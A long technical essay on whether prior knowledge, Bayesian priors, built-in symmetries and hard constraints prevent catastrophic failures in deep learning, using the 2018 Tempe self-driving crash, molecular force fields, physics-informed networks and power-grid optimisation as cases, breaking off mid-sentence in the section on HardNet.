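# Prior Knowledge in Deep Learning and Whether Bayesian Priors Prevent Catastrophic Failures

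## Prior knowledge, Bayesian inference and catastrophic failure

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits large neural networks to data. Prior knowledge is anything the designers know about a task that the network does not learn from its training examples, such as a law of physics or the rough frequency of a disease. One way to give a network such knowledge is a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over models or hypotheses that engineers fix before looking at the data. Much of the interest in priors comes from safety, because the worst errors tend to occur in situations with few or no training examples. But priors may not prevent those errors. Prior knowledge can be wrong, and even knowledge that is nearly always right can fail in a rare case, as it did in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018.

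### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away.

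| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating: vehicle, other | alternating: next lane, stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
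| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

Two design choices account for most of this. First, the software gave each object a goal according to its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane, while an "other" object got no goal and was treated as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, although the software could project a crossing path from their observed speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Second, whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, so it treated the woman as a new object each time, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

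The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. Uber had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency response because it worried about false alarms. It relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The software's assumptions about traffic therefore explain only part of the crash.

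They did matter, though. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran its own simulation, replaying the sensor data through a newer version of the software. That version labelled the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version also contained other changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping the object's history.

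### Training, and the errors that averages hide

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, use the example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. The network takes the sensor readings $x$ and returns a score $f_w(x)$, where $w$ stands for the weights. A loss function $L$ measures how far the score lies from the correct label $y$. Training means looking for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

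$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_w(x_i))$$

The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the small change in the weights that lowers this average fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Engineers then test the network on examples they held back.

A good test result carries over to real use only if the real inputs resemble the test inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. Physicists run into it because they train models on simulated particles, and their simulators are imperfect.

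Some errors also matter far more than others. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophe as an error that cannot be repaired, such as a car crash, which good driving afterwards does not make up for. A slightly wider definition of catastrophic failure also includes rare errors that do far more harm than ordinary ones. Average loss is a poor guide to either kind. Suppose one input in a million leads to a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. A training set of 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no such input, in which case the disaster has no effect on the average loss that training minimises.

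Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that a network's behaviour on inputs absent from its training data depends entirely on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some functions over others. So some kind of prior always shapes its behaviour where there is no training data, whether or not anybody chose that prior.

Plaut and colleagues use a simple example to show why learning by trial and error cannot fill the gap. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells it which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, by supplying prior knowledge, or by letting the agent ask for help. Plaut and colleagues let their agent consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and they prove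 that both the rate at which it asks for help and its average shortfall against the mentor shrink towards zero over time. They describe the agent as starting with no prior knowledge, but the proof needs a measure of which situations are similar and assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to others nearby. On a broad definition, these are also important prior knowledge.

### Bayes' rule and improbable hypotheses

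Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_k P(D \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, $P(D \mid h)$ is how likely the data would be if $h$ were true, and $P(h \mid D)$ is the posterior. The sum is over all the hypotheses under consideration.

Let $h$ be "this object is about to cross the road", with a prior probability of 0.001, and suppose the sensors return a reading that is 100 times likelier if $h$ is true than if it is false. The posterior is

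$$\frac{0.001 \times 100}{0.001 \times 100 + 0.999 \times 1} = \frac{0.1}{1.099} \approx 0.09$$

A second, independent reading of the same strength raises the probability to about 0.91, and a third to 0.999. If the prior is 0, the numerator in Bayes' rule is also 0, so the probability stays at 0 however many readings follow. But even if the prior is one in a billion, five such readings raise the probability above 0.9.

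The comparison is useful even if Uber's software calculated nothing like this. Leaving midblock crossing out of the list of goals resembles setting a prior at or near zero. Each time the software changed the object's label, it dropped the tracking history, which resembles discarding the posterior and starting again from the prior. With a small but nonzero prior, the software could still reach the right answer, but it would take longer. In Tempe it had 5.6 seconds before impact, and 4.4 of them passed before it predicted a collision.

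A network can also learn a prior that nobody specified. Duarte and colleagues show that a standard two-class network learns to approximate a posterior whose prior is the frequency of each class in the training set. Engineers often train on equal numbers of both classes. For the single reading above, a network trained that way would give a probability of $100/101$, or 0.99, but the correct probability on a street with one crosser per thousand objects is 0.09. Engineers can convert one number into the other if they know the true frequency, but for rare events they often do not.

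In a Bayesian treatment of deep learning the hypotheses are settings of the network's weights. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ gives a probability to each setting, and where the data leave a weight undetermined the prior decides. To make a forecast $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages over all the settings:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This average is the posterior predictive. Ordinary training takes much less computation and keeps only one setting of the weights. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, that setting approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable setting given the data and a bell-curve prior centred on zero. Wilson (2020) argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that MAP training is hardly Bayesian, because it relies on one hypothesis when many others fit the data about as well.

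A toy example shows the risk of relying on a single network. Three networks fit the training data, with posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their predicted probabilities that the object ahead will cross are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The MAP estimate is the first network, so the forecast is 0.01. The posterior predictive probability is 0.102, about ten times as high, because the average includes the third network's prediction.

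But averaging cannot add a hypothesis that was never in the set. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the prior gives no weight to the truth or anything close to it. Wilson notes that more data can also make the forecasts worse if the truth is a mixture of several hypotheses, because averaging assumes that exactly one is correct and converges on one as data accumulate.

The spread among the three answers is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, like the next toss of a fair coin, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. The boundary between the two depends on the set-up. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something extra about each case can reduce even the supposedly irreducible aleatoric uncertainty.

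Wilson argues that epistemic uncertainty should grow away from the training data, because more functions remain consistent with what the network has seen. If it reliably did, a Bayesian network could indicate when its predictions were unreliable. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that researchers use the two terms for several different mathematical quantities, and they call claims about how uncertainty changes with distance from the data misleading. A decision can be optimal under a model's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly. They propose starting from the decision and its possible losses, and defining uncertainty as the loss one expects from the best available action. That seems a better approach for safety, where an error of 0.09 in a probability may matter enormously or not at all, but it does not make the model's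 beliefs more accurate.

### Four places to put knowledge

A probability distribution is only one way to encode what designers know. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer et al., 2019) surveys methods that combine data with a separate, pre-existing source of knowledge, and sorts them by where the knowledge enters the learning process.

Prior knowledge can go into the training data, for instance as simulated street scenes in different weather and light. It can also go into the set of possible models. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, is structured to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Prior knowledge can go into the learning algorithm too, usually as an extra term in the loss. For example, water in a lake does not get less dense with depth, so the extra term penalizes predictions that it does, in proportion to the violation.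 Von Rueden and colleagues also place informative Bayesian priors in the learning algorithm category, since these priors pull training towards some answers. Lastly, engineers can check the finished model's outputs against known constraints and discard or flag those that break them.

These entry points differ in whether they rule functions out. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) review 212 studies of machines that wear out and break. They explain that extra data and loss penalties steer training towards certain functions, but only a change to the model's design rules any out. Their field needs outside knowledge because catastrophic breakdowns are rare and there are few records of them. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines, but Braun and colleagues found too little evidence for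 some of the other claimed benefits, which include better generalisation and a grasp of cause and effect.

Richard Sutton's well-known essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that building in human knowledge is wasted effort because general methods with more data and computation eventually do better, and the record of large language models mostly supports him. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) replies that those successes depended on fast feedback. A million checks take 12 days at one second each, but 114 years at one hour each. In the paper's experiment on writing code for graphics chips, where a check takes minutes, expert-designed stages beat the purely data-driven baselines. Writing code is very different from avoiding car crashes, but the feedback problem is worse for catastrophes because each piece of feedback is itself a disaster.

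### Three ways a prior could prevent a rare error

Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow a list of strategies from older branches of engineering, and three of them match things a prior might do.

A prior could rule the error out by excluding every model that can produce the dangerous output. Gaps in the training data would then not matter. The engineering counterpart is inherently safe design, such as filling an airship with something other than hydrogen. The risk, as in Tempe, is that the designer may also exclude a possibility that is true.

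It could reveal ignorance, so that a fallback takes over. Electrical fuses work on this principle, and so does a classifier with a reject option, which passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. In the toy case, answers of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 are a good reason to decline. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that the usual trigger, closeness to the boundary between two classes, means little in regions without training data, because the boundary there is a guess. The fallback also has to work, and a person can't serve as one when the decision is due in milliseconds. Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the woman, which in hindsight looks like a clear signal of ignorance, but the system was not designed to act on it.

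A prior could instead make decisions cautious, as a bridge builder does by designing for more than the expected load. If braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1 and hitting someone has a loss of 50, the MAP forecast of 0.01 gives driving on an expected loss of 0.5, so the car drives on. The averaged forecast of 0.102 gives an expected loss of 5.1, so the car brakes. But if the third network's posterior probability is cut to 0.001 and the rest is split two to one between the others, the averaged forecast falls to about 0.014 and the expected loss to 0.7, so the car drives on. A rule that prepares for the worst hypothesis not yet ruled out would still brake, because the expected loss of driving on is 45 under the third network.

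A car following such a rule would also often brake for harmless objects like plastic bags. Uber's one-second pause was meant to avoid these false alarms. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph.

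## Symmetries and conservation laws built into the architecture

Convolutional networks are a familiar example of an architecture that rules out some functions. Suppose a layer turns a greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels into another of the same size. If every output pixel depends on every input pixel through its own weight, the layer has 1.6 billion weights. A convolutional layer instead computes each output pixel from a small patch of the input, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and uses the same nine weights at every position. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's output also moves ten pixels to the right (except near the edges), so the network does not have to learn to recognize cats separately at each position.

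In Bayesian terms, this weight sharing is a prior that assigns zero probability to every setting of the weights in which the copies differ, so no amount of training data can override it.

### Equivariance

The general name for this property is equivariance. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues give the usual definition. A network $f$ is equivariant to a group of transformations if

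$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in the group and every input $x$. Transforming the input first and then running the network gives the same answer as running the network first and then transforming its output. If the output does not change at all, the network is invariant. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it and its energy should stay the same, so forces are equivariant and energy is invariant.

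A quarter turn in the plane sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The function that squares each coordinate fails the test because the result depends on whether the turn comes first. Squaring $(1, 2)$ gives $(1, 4)$, which the turn sends to $(-4, 1)$, while turning first gives $(-2, 1)$, which squares to $(4, 1)$. The function that multiplies a vector by its squared length passes. Both orders send $(1, 2)$ to $(-10, 5)$.

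The second function works because length does not depend on direction, and engineers use the same idea to build layers. A simple layer that computes a vector for atom $i$ from the positions $r$ of all the atoms is

$$f_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\lVert r_i - r_j \rVert)\,(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that takes a distance and returns a number. Rotating the molecule doesn't change the distances, but it rotates each arrow $r_i - r_j$, so the sum rotates with them. This is true for any weights in $\phi$, even the random ones before training, and for stacks of such layers. However, distances between pairs of atoms leave out information such as the angles between bonds. More elaborate designs pass richer geometric quantities between layers, but they take more computation.

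Another way to build in rotational symmetry is to run an ordinary network on rotated copies of the input, rotate the outputs back and average them. Four runs give exact equivariance to quarter turns, but any finite number of runs gives only approximate equivariance to all rotations.

Building in a symmetry can also help a network learn more than the symmetry itself. In *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how a wave spreads, then checked which input points influenced each output point. These input points should form an arc. One standard network had an average error of 2.77%, but it also responded to scattered points outside the arc. Building in quarter-turn symmetry removed these stray responses. A different network traced the arc better than the standard one despite a slightly higher average error of 3.00%, so average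 error was a poor guide to whether a network had learned the physics.

### Energy conservation

Molecular simulation offers the best evidence on what happens when engineers leave a physical law out of a network's design. The software computes the force on every atom, updates the atoms' positions for a time step of about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds), and repeats this up to millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so chemists train networks to approximate them.

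A conservative force model outputs a single number, the potential energy $V$, and computes the forces as its downhill slope, $F = -\nabla V$. The work that such forces do along any path is the energy at the start minus the energy at the end. On a closed loop the two are equal:

$$\oint F \cdot dr = V(\text{start}) - V(\text{end}) = 0$$

The result holds for any smooth function $V$, even a badly wrong one. A direct force model outputs forces without computing an energy, so the work they do around a closed loop need not be zero. For example, the field $F(x, y) = c(-y, x)$ with $c > 0$ points counterclockwise along the unit circle with strength $c$. The circle has length $2\pi$, so a particle gains $2\pi c$ of energy on each counterclockwise trip. This field also passes the rotation test above, so a model can respect rotational symmetry exactly and still fail to conserve energy.

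Whether forces come from an energy can also be tested locally. If they do, the effect of moving atom A on the force on atom B must match the effect of moving B on the force on A. That is, the matrix of derivatives of the forces (the Jacobian) must be symmetric. For the swirl, $\partial F_x / \partial y$ is $-c$ and $\partial F_y / \partial x$ is $c$, so the test fails for any nonzero $c$.

Engineers accept this risk mainly for speed. According to the November 2026 review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, computing forces from the slope of an energy takes two to three times as long as predicting them directly, and direct models sometimes have lower reported errors on benchmarks.

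### Simulations that heat up or collapse

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) tested how predicting forces directly, instead of deriving them from an energy, affects simulations of liquid water. It compared conservative and direct versions of one architecture, PET, trained on the same data, and also ran ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not been trained on this dataset. The asymmetric part of the Jacobian was only 0.4% of its overall size for the direct PET model and 1.5% for ORB. But for atoms about 6 ångströms apart, the asymmetric part was about as large as the whole interaction.

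One test moved and deformed a single water molecule, then returned it to its starting position, while all the other atoms stayed fixed. The conservative models' forces did no net work, to within rounding error. The direct PET model's forces added 132 millielectronvolts, about five times the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

They then simulated an isolated box of water, whose total energy should stay constant. With the conservative model, the temperature fluctuated around its initial value. With direct PET, it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond ($10^{-12}$ seconds), fast enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. ORB heated the water ten times faster, although it had added only 15 millielectronvolts on the test loop, so a single loop is evidently a poor predictor of heating.

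Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold a target temperature. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately controlled the heating, but it slowed the water's diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the gain in simulation speed. A gentler thermostat that rescales all the speeds together kept the average temperature almost exactly on target, but it didn't keep hydrogen and oxygen each at the right temperature.

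| Model, with the gentler thermostat | Average error (K) | Hydrogen (K) | Oxygen (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, conservative | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| PET, direct | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB, direct | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |
| PET, hybrid | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Under ORB, the hydrogen atoms were about 106 degrees hotter than the oxygen atoms in the same liquid, although the average temperature was off by one degree. The hybrid model in the last row uses direct forces at every step and corrects them with conservative forces at every eighth step. It ran about 20% slower than direct forces alone, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

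In an earlier benchmark, *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that some simulations collapsed outright. They ran nine force models on small molecules, water, a peptide and a battery material, and counted a run as failed once bonds or the spacing of atoms left the physically plausible range. Two of the models differ mainly in how they obtain forces: GemNet-T computes them from an energy, while GemNet-dT predicts them directly. On the peptide, GemNet-T completed all six simulations and GemNet-dT completed none, even though its force error was 6% lower. But both models completed every run on the battery material, and on aspirin GemNet-dT lasted longer, averaging 192 picoseconds against 72 for GemNet-T. Energy conservation seems to help stability in some systems, but it is clearly not the only factor.

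### Force models in 2025 and 2026

Newer force models are far more accurate, and the errors from direct forces should shrink as accuracy improves, because the true forces are conservative. Still, the leading designs have mostly used direct forces to save time during training and kept the finished model conservative. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a version of PET with 730 million weights on direct forces, then fine-tuned it to compute forces from its energy. They found that direct models often did worse in practical calculations even when their test errors matched or beat those of conservative models. They recommend using direct forces for pretraining, or alongside conservative forces in simulations.

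Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the hybrid method. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) argues that drift and runaway instability limit purely direct models to simulations too short for realistic use.

Predicting forces directly can be reasonable for shorter tasks. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a system that uses separate networks for energy and forces, which gives up strict energy conservation. The system beat a leading conservative model at relaxation, the search for a nearby arrangement of atoms with minimal energy. Relaxation typically takes hundreds of steps, so small errors have much less time to build up than in a simulation with millions.

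### Whether scale makes built-in structure unnecessary

The larger dispute is about rotations. A network without built-in rotational symmetry can learn it through data augmentation, or training on randomly rotated copies of the examples. If Sutton is right that general methods eventually beat built-in knowledge, augmentation should be enough.

The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold 2 produced its three-dimensional coordinates with a module equivariant to rotations and shifts (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). AlphaFold 3 dropped this design. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing most of the old module's complexity had reduced accuracy only modestly, and that its protein-specific geometry was awkward for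 other molecules. AlphaFold 3 works on raw coordinates and trains with random rotations. It predicted protein structures more accurately than AlphaFold 2 and handled many more kinds of molecule. But the developers changed much else at the same time, including the training method, so the result shows that a system can be highly accurate without equivariance, not that dropping equivariance helped.

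Brehmer and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and an equivariant transformer to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects, using from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. The equivariant model had about half the loss at every level of compute. At the rate the standard model improved, it would need roughly 13 times as much compute to catch up. The gap was wider with little data, but augmentation removed the extra difference when training repeated the examples thousands of times.

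Their comparison counts arithmetic operations, but chips run standard transformers more efficiently. Two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, which might cancel most of the advantage. The largest compute budget was also about a millionth of what the biggest language models used at the time.

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four force models on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that equivariant models' advantage grew with scale. Tenfold more compute cut the unconstrained model's error by about 28% and that of the most elaborate equivariant model, eSEN, by about 60%. Penalizing the unconstrained model during training for breaking rotational symmetry did not make its error fall faster with compute.

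Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much of an unconstrained network's loss comes from imperfect equivariance, meaning that its predictions don't rotate exactly with its input. They ran a network on rotated copies of a molecule, rotated the predictions back, and measured their spread. A squared-error loss is exactly the sum of this spread and the error of the average prediction. For a force model, the spread fell to 0.1% of the loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For a protein generator, it was still up to about 6% at some noise levels after a million steps. Networks with equivariance built in can run 10 to 100 times slower, so Shen and colleagues suggest that unconstrained ones may be the better use of computing time.

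Both findings can be true. If imperfect symmetry accounts for so little of the error, the growing advantage that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found must come mostly from something else in the equivariant designs, perhaps a more efficient use of their weights. They also used a basic unconstrained model because transformers had proved unstable in their tests. PET, a transformer-based model without built-in rotational symmetry, does much better against eSEN. On a benchmark of small molecules and water, Bigi and colleagues report lower energy errors for PET than for eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five, with what they estimate was similar training compute. PET and eSEN were practically tied on a test of which candidate materials are stable.

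The evidence since then has not settled the question. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend towards unconstrained transformers for molecules and materials. But *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that an equivariant counterpart to one such model, built by the same developers, learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks. Large models can therefore do without built-in rotational symmetry, and whether it is still worth having depends on the particular designs and how fast they run.

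This conclusion does not extend to every kind of structure. Bigi and colleagues estimate that learning rotational symmetry takes about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings, which is feasible because large datasets already contain similar surroundings in many orientations. Learning that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms does not matter would take $30!$ copies, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$, and almost all force models build that symmetry in. Energy conservation has no simple augmentation, because it constrains how the forces change from one arrangement of atoms to the next. In a structure of 30 atoms, 4,005 pairs of derivatives must match, and checking them during training takes too much computation.

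### What the guarantee covers

A property built into the architecture holds on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, where a learned symmetry may fail. It does not guarantee anything else, including accurate predictions. For example, a model that assigns zero energy to every arrangement of atoms conserves energy and respects every rotation, but it is useless for predicting forces because it always predicts zero.

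Accurate conservative models can fail too. In the water test by Fu and colleagues, GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine models, yet its simulations collapsed after an average of 25 picoseconds out of a planned 500. Training on nine times as much data did not make it stable. Such collapses happen when the model predicts an extreme force in an arrangement it has learned badly, the atoms jump to an even less familiar arrangement, and the next prediction is worse. Conserving energy does not prevent this, because energy can stay constant on a wrong energy surface while the molecule flies apart. NequIP, an equivariant and conservative model, was the best overall on the small molecules and water. On the peptide it failed in one of six runs, which started from a shape that was rare in its training data.

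The guarantee of energy conservation also depends on how the model is implemented. The proof that conservative forces do no work around a loop assumes that the energy is smooth. Many models let each atom interact with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so the energy can jump when one neighbour replaces another. In *From Evaluation to Design* (2026), a model that computed its forces from an energy failed to conserve energy because of these jumps, and a smooth way of choosing neighbours fixed the problem.

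The built-in property also has to be true of the task. The colliding objects in the experiment by Brehmer and colleagues obey rotational symmetry only if the direction of gravity is one of the inputs and rotates with the scene. Without that input, an equivariant network could not learn which way a dropped ball falls, no matter how many falling balls were in its training data.

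## Known rules as penalties and as hard limits

Symmetries are easy to build into the architecture because they hold for every input and have a simple mathematical form. Many other rules are harder to build in, such as the maximum load on a power line or the duty to stop for a school bus. Engineers usually impose these rules as soft or hard constraints. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss, like the earlier one for the density of lake water. A hard constraint changes how the model computes its output so that it cannot break the rule.

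Suppose a model predicts a single number $y$. The data point to 12, but a known rule caps $y$ at 10. Training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ minimises

$$(y-12)^2 + \lambda\,\max(0,\,y-10)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $y = 10 + 2/(1+\lambda)$. The answer is 11 for $\lambda = 1$, 10.2 for $\lambda = 9$ and 10.02 for $\lambda = 99$. No finite $\lambda$ gives 10, because the penalty is almost flat just above the limit, while a higher value still fits the data better. A projection, which moves the answer to the nearest permitted value, gives exactly 10.

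Making the penalty proportional to the excess instead of its square can close this gap, since any $\lambda$ of 4 or more then gives exactly 10. But that only works for one number and one training example. A network uses the same weights for many inputs, and the penalty acts only during training, so the network can still break the rule on a new input. In Bayesian terms, a penalty resembles a prior that makes rule-breaking functions improbable but not impossible.

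*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) shows that a penalty for breaking known rules can do little outside the training data. Min and Azizan trained networks to fit a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with rules about which regions the curve had to avoid, and tested them between −2 and 2. The network with a penalty, which acted only at the training points, broke the rules by 0.69 on average, slightly more than a network with no rules (0.60), and its squared error was also higher. A network with a hard constraint never broke the rules, and its squared error was less than a tenth of either of the other networks'.

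### Physics-informed neural networks

The best-known use of penalties is the physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which takes a position and a time and returns a physical quantity such as temperature. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) describes its loss as a weighted sum of two parts. The first measures the misfit to observations and to known starting and boundary conditions. The second measures how badly the network's output violates the governing equation. The second part requires no measurements, so engineers can check the equation at as many randomly chosen points, called collocation points, as they like.

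Take the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at speed $\beta$ without changing shape:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

If the pattern starts as $\sin x$, the solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$. The PINN's loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\bigl(u(x_i,0)-\sin x_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^2_{(x_j,\,t_j)}$$

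plus a term for the boundaries. The first sum compares the output with the starting pattern at $N_u$ points, and the second checks the equation at $N_f$ collocation points.

This problem has a one-line exact solution, but Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* that ordinary PINNs could solve it only for small $\beta$. The table gives the PINNs' average errors relative to the exact solution.

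| Speed $\beta$ | Ordinary training | Gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The ordinary PINN at $\beta = 40$ was barely more accurate than a network that outputs zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. The zero function also satisfies the convection equation exactly and violates only the initial condition, so a small equation penalty is weak evidence that a network has found the right solution.

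The network was large enough to represent the solution, but training failed to find it. The equation term made the loss surface rugged, and the optimiser got stuck. Lowering $\lambda$ smoothed the surface but gave solutions that did not satisfy the equation. Gradual training, in the last column, starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it in steps, reusing the weights each time. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also trained networks on successive short time intervals instead of the whole period at once. On a reaction-diffusion equation, this cut the error from 51% to about 1%.

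Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed neural networks* (2025) combines automatic tuning of the loss weights with distance functions, which build boundary conditions into the output. For the convection problem, one could define the output as $\sin x + t\,N(x,t)$, where $N$ is the network. At $t=0$ this equals $\sin x$ whatever the network's weights are, so the starting condition becomes a hard constraint. Wang, Piermarini and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning*, treat the equations as constraints on training. Each update combines a step towards satisfying the constraints with a step that improves the fit and, to a first approximation, does not disturb them. They report better results than with penalties. But a constraint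 imposed at a finite set of points is not guaranteed to hold between them.

Better training doesn't help if the equation is wrong. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) deliberately trained PINNs with wrong coefficients. In one test, where a moving lid drives the flow in a closed box, errors of 5% to 100% in the coefficient changed the solution by 26% to 71%, but the training loss stayed within the normal variation between runs. Incomplete training probably explains part of that change. In an early comparison on a simpler flow equation, a 50% error in the coefficient changed the networks less than a different random start did.

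They also propose a check that needs only the finished network. It splits the equation's error into a part $A$ without the coefficient $\nu$ and a part $B$ that $\nu$ multiplies, so that the error is $A - \nu B$. The value that fits the network's own output best is

$$\hat{\nu} = \frac{A^\top B}{B^\top B}$$

For the convection equation, $A$ is $\partial u/\partial t$ and $B$ is $-\partial u/\partial x$. A network that has learned $\sin(x-30t)$ gives $\hat\nu = 30$, even if its documentation lists a speed of 20. On the simpler flow equation, the check raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correct networks and caught every coefficient that was off by 2% or more. It can reveal a typo or a unit mix-up. But it compares the network with its documentation, so it can't detect a documented value that is physically wrong or a force missing from the equation.

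### Hard limits on a power grid

Power grids are a common test for hard constraints because operators know the rules precisely and must apply them quickly. In the optimal power flow problem, an operator chooses each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost. The outputs must obey the physics of the network and stay within limits on generators, lines and voltages. Conventional solvers handle the full (AC) problem but are slow on large grids, so operators often solve a simplified linear (DC) version, whose solutions don't exactly satisfy the AC equations.

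*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) enforces the rules in two stages, completion and correction. Suppose generators A and B must together supply 100 megawatts, and B can produce at most 25. The network outputs only A's share, say 70. Completion subtracts this from 100 to get B's share, 30, so supply equals demand exactly. Correction then lowers B toward its limit in small steps, raising A by the same amount each time. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the excess. After five steps B is at 26.6 megawatts, still above its limit, and more steps would bring it closer to 25.

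Donti and colleagues also used five correction steps on a grid with 57 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. DC3 ran about ten times as fast as a conventional solver, with an average cost of 3.82 against the solver's 3.81. Most of that speedup came from a graphics chip; on an ordinary processor, DC3 was only slightly faster. A network trained with penalties alone had a cost of 3.69, lower than the true minimum, because its supply didn't match demand. DC3's cost was also below the minimum in 3 of the 100 test cases, by up to 5.5%, which means it slightly broke the rules in those cases.

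HardNet avoids the repeated steps. If the rules require $b_l \le Ay \le b_u$ for an output $y$, it replaces the network's raw output $f$ with

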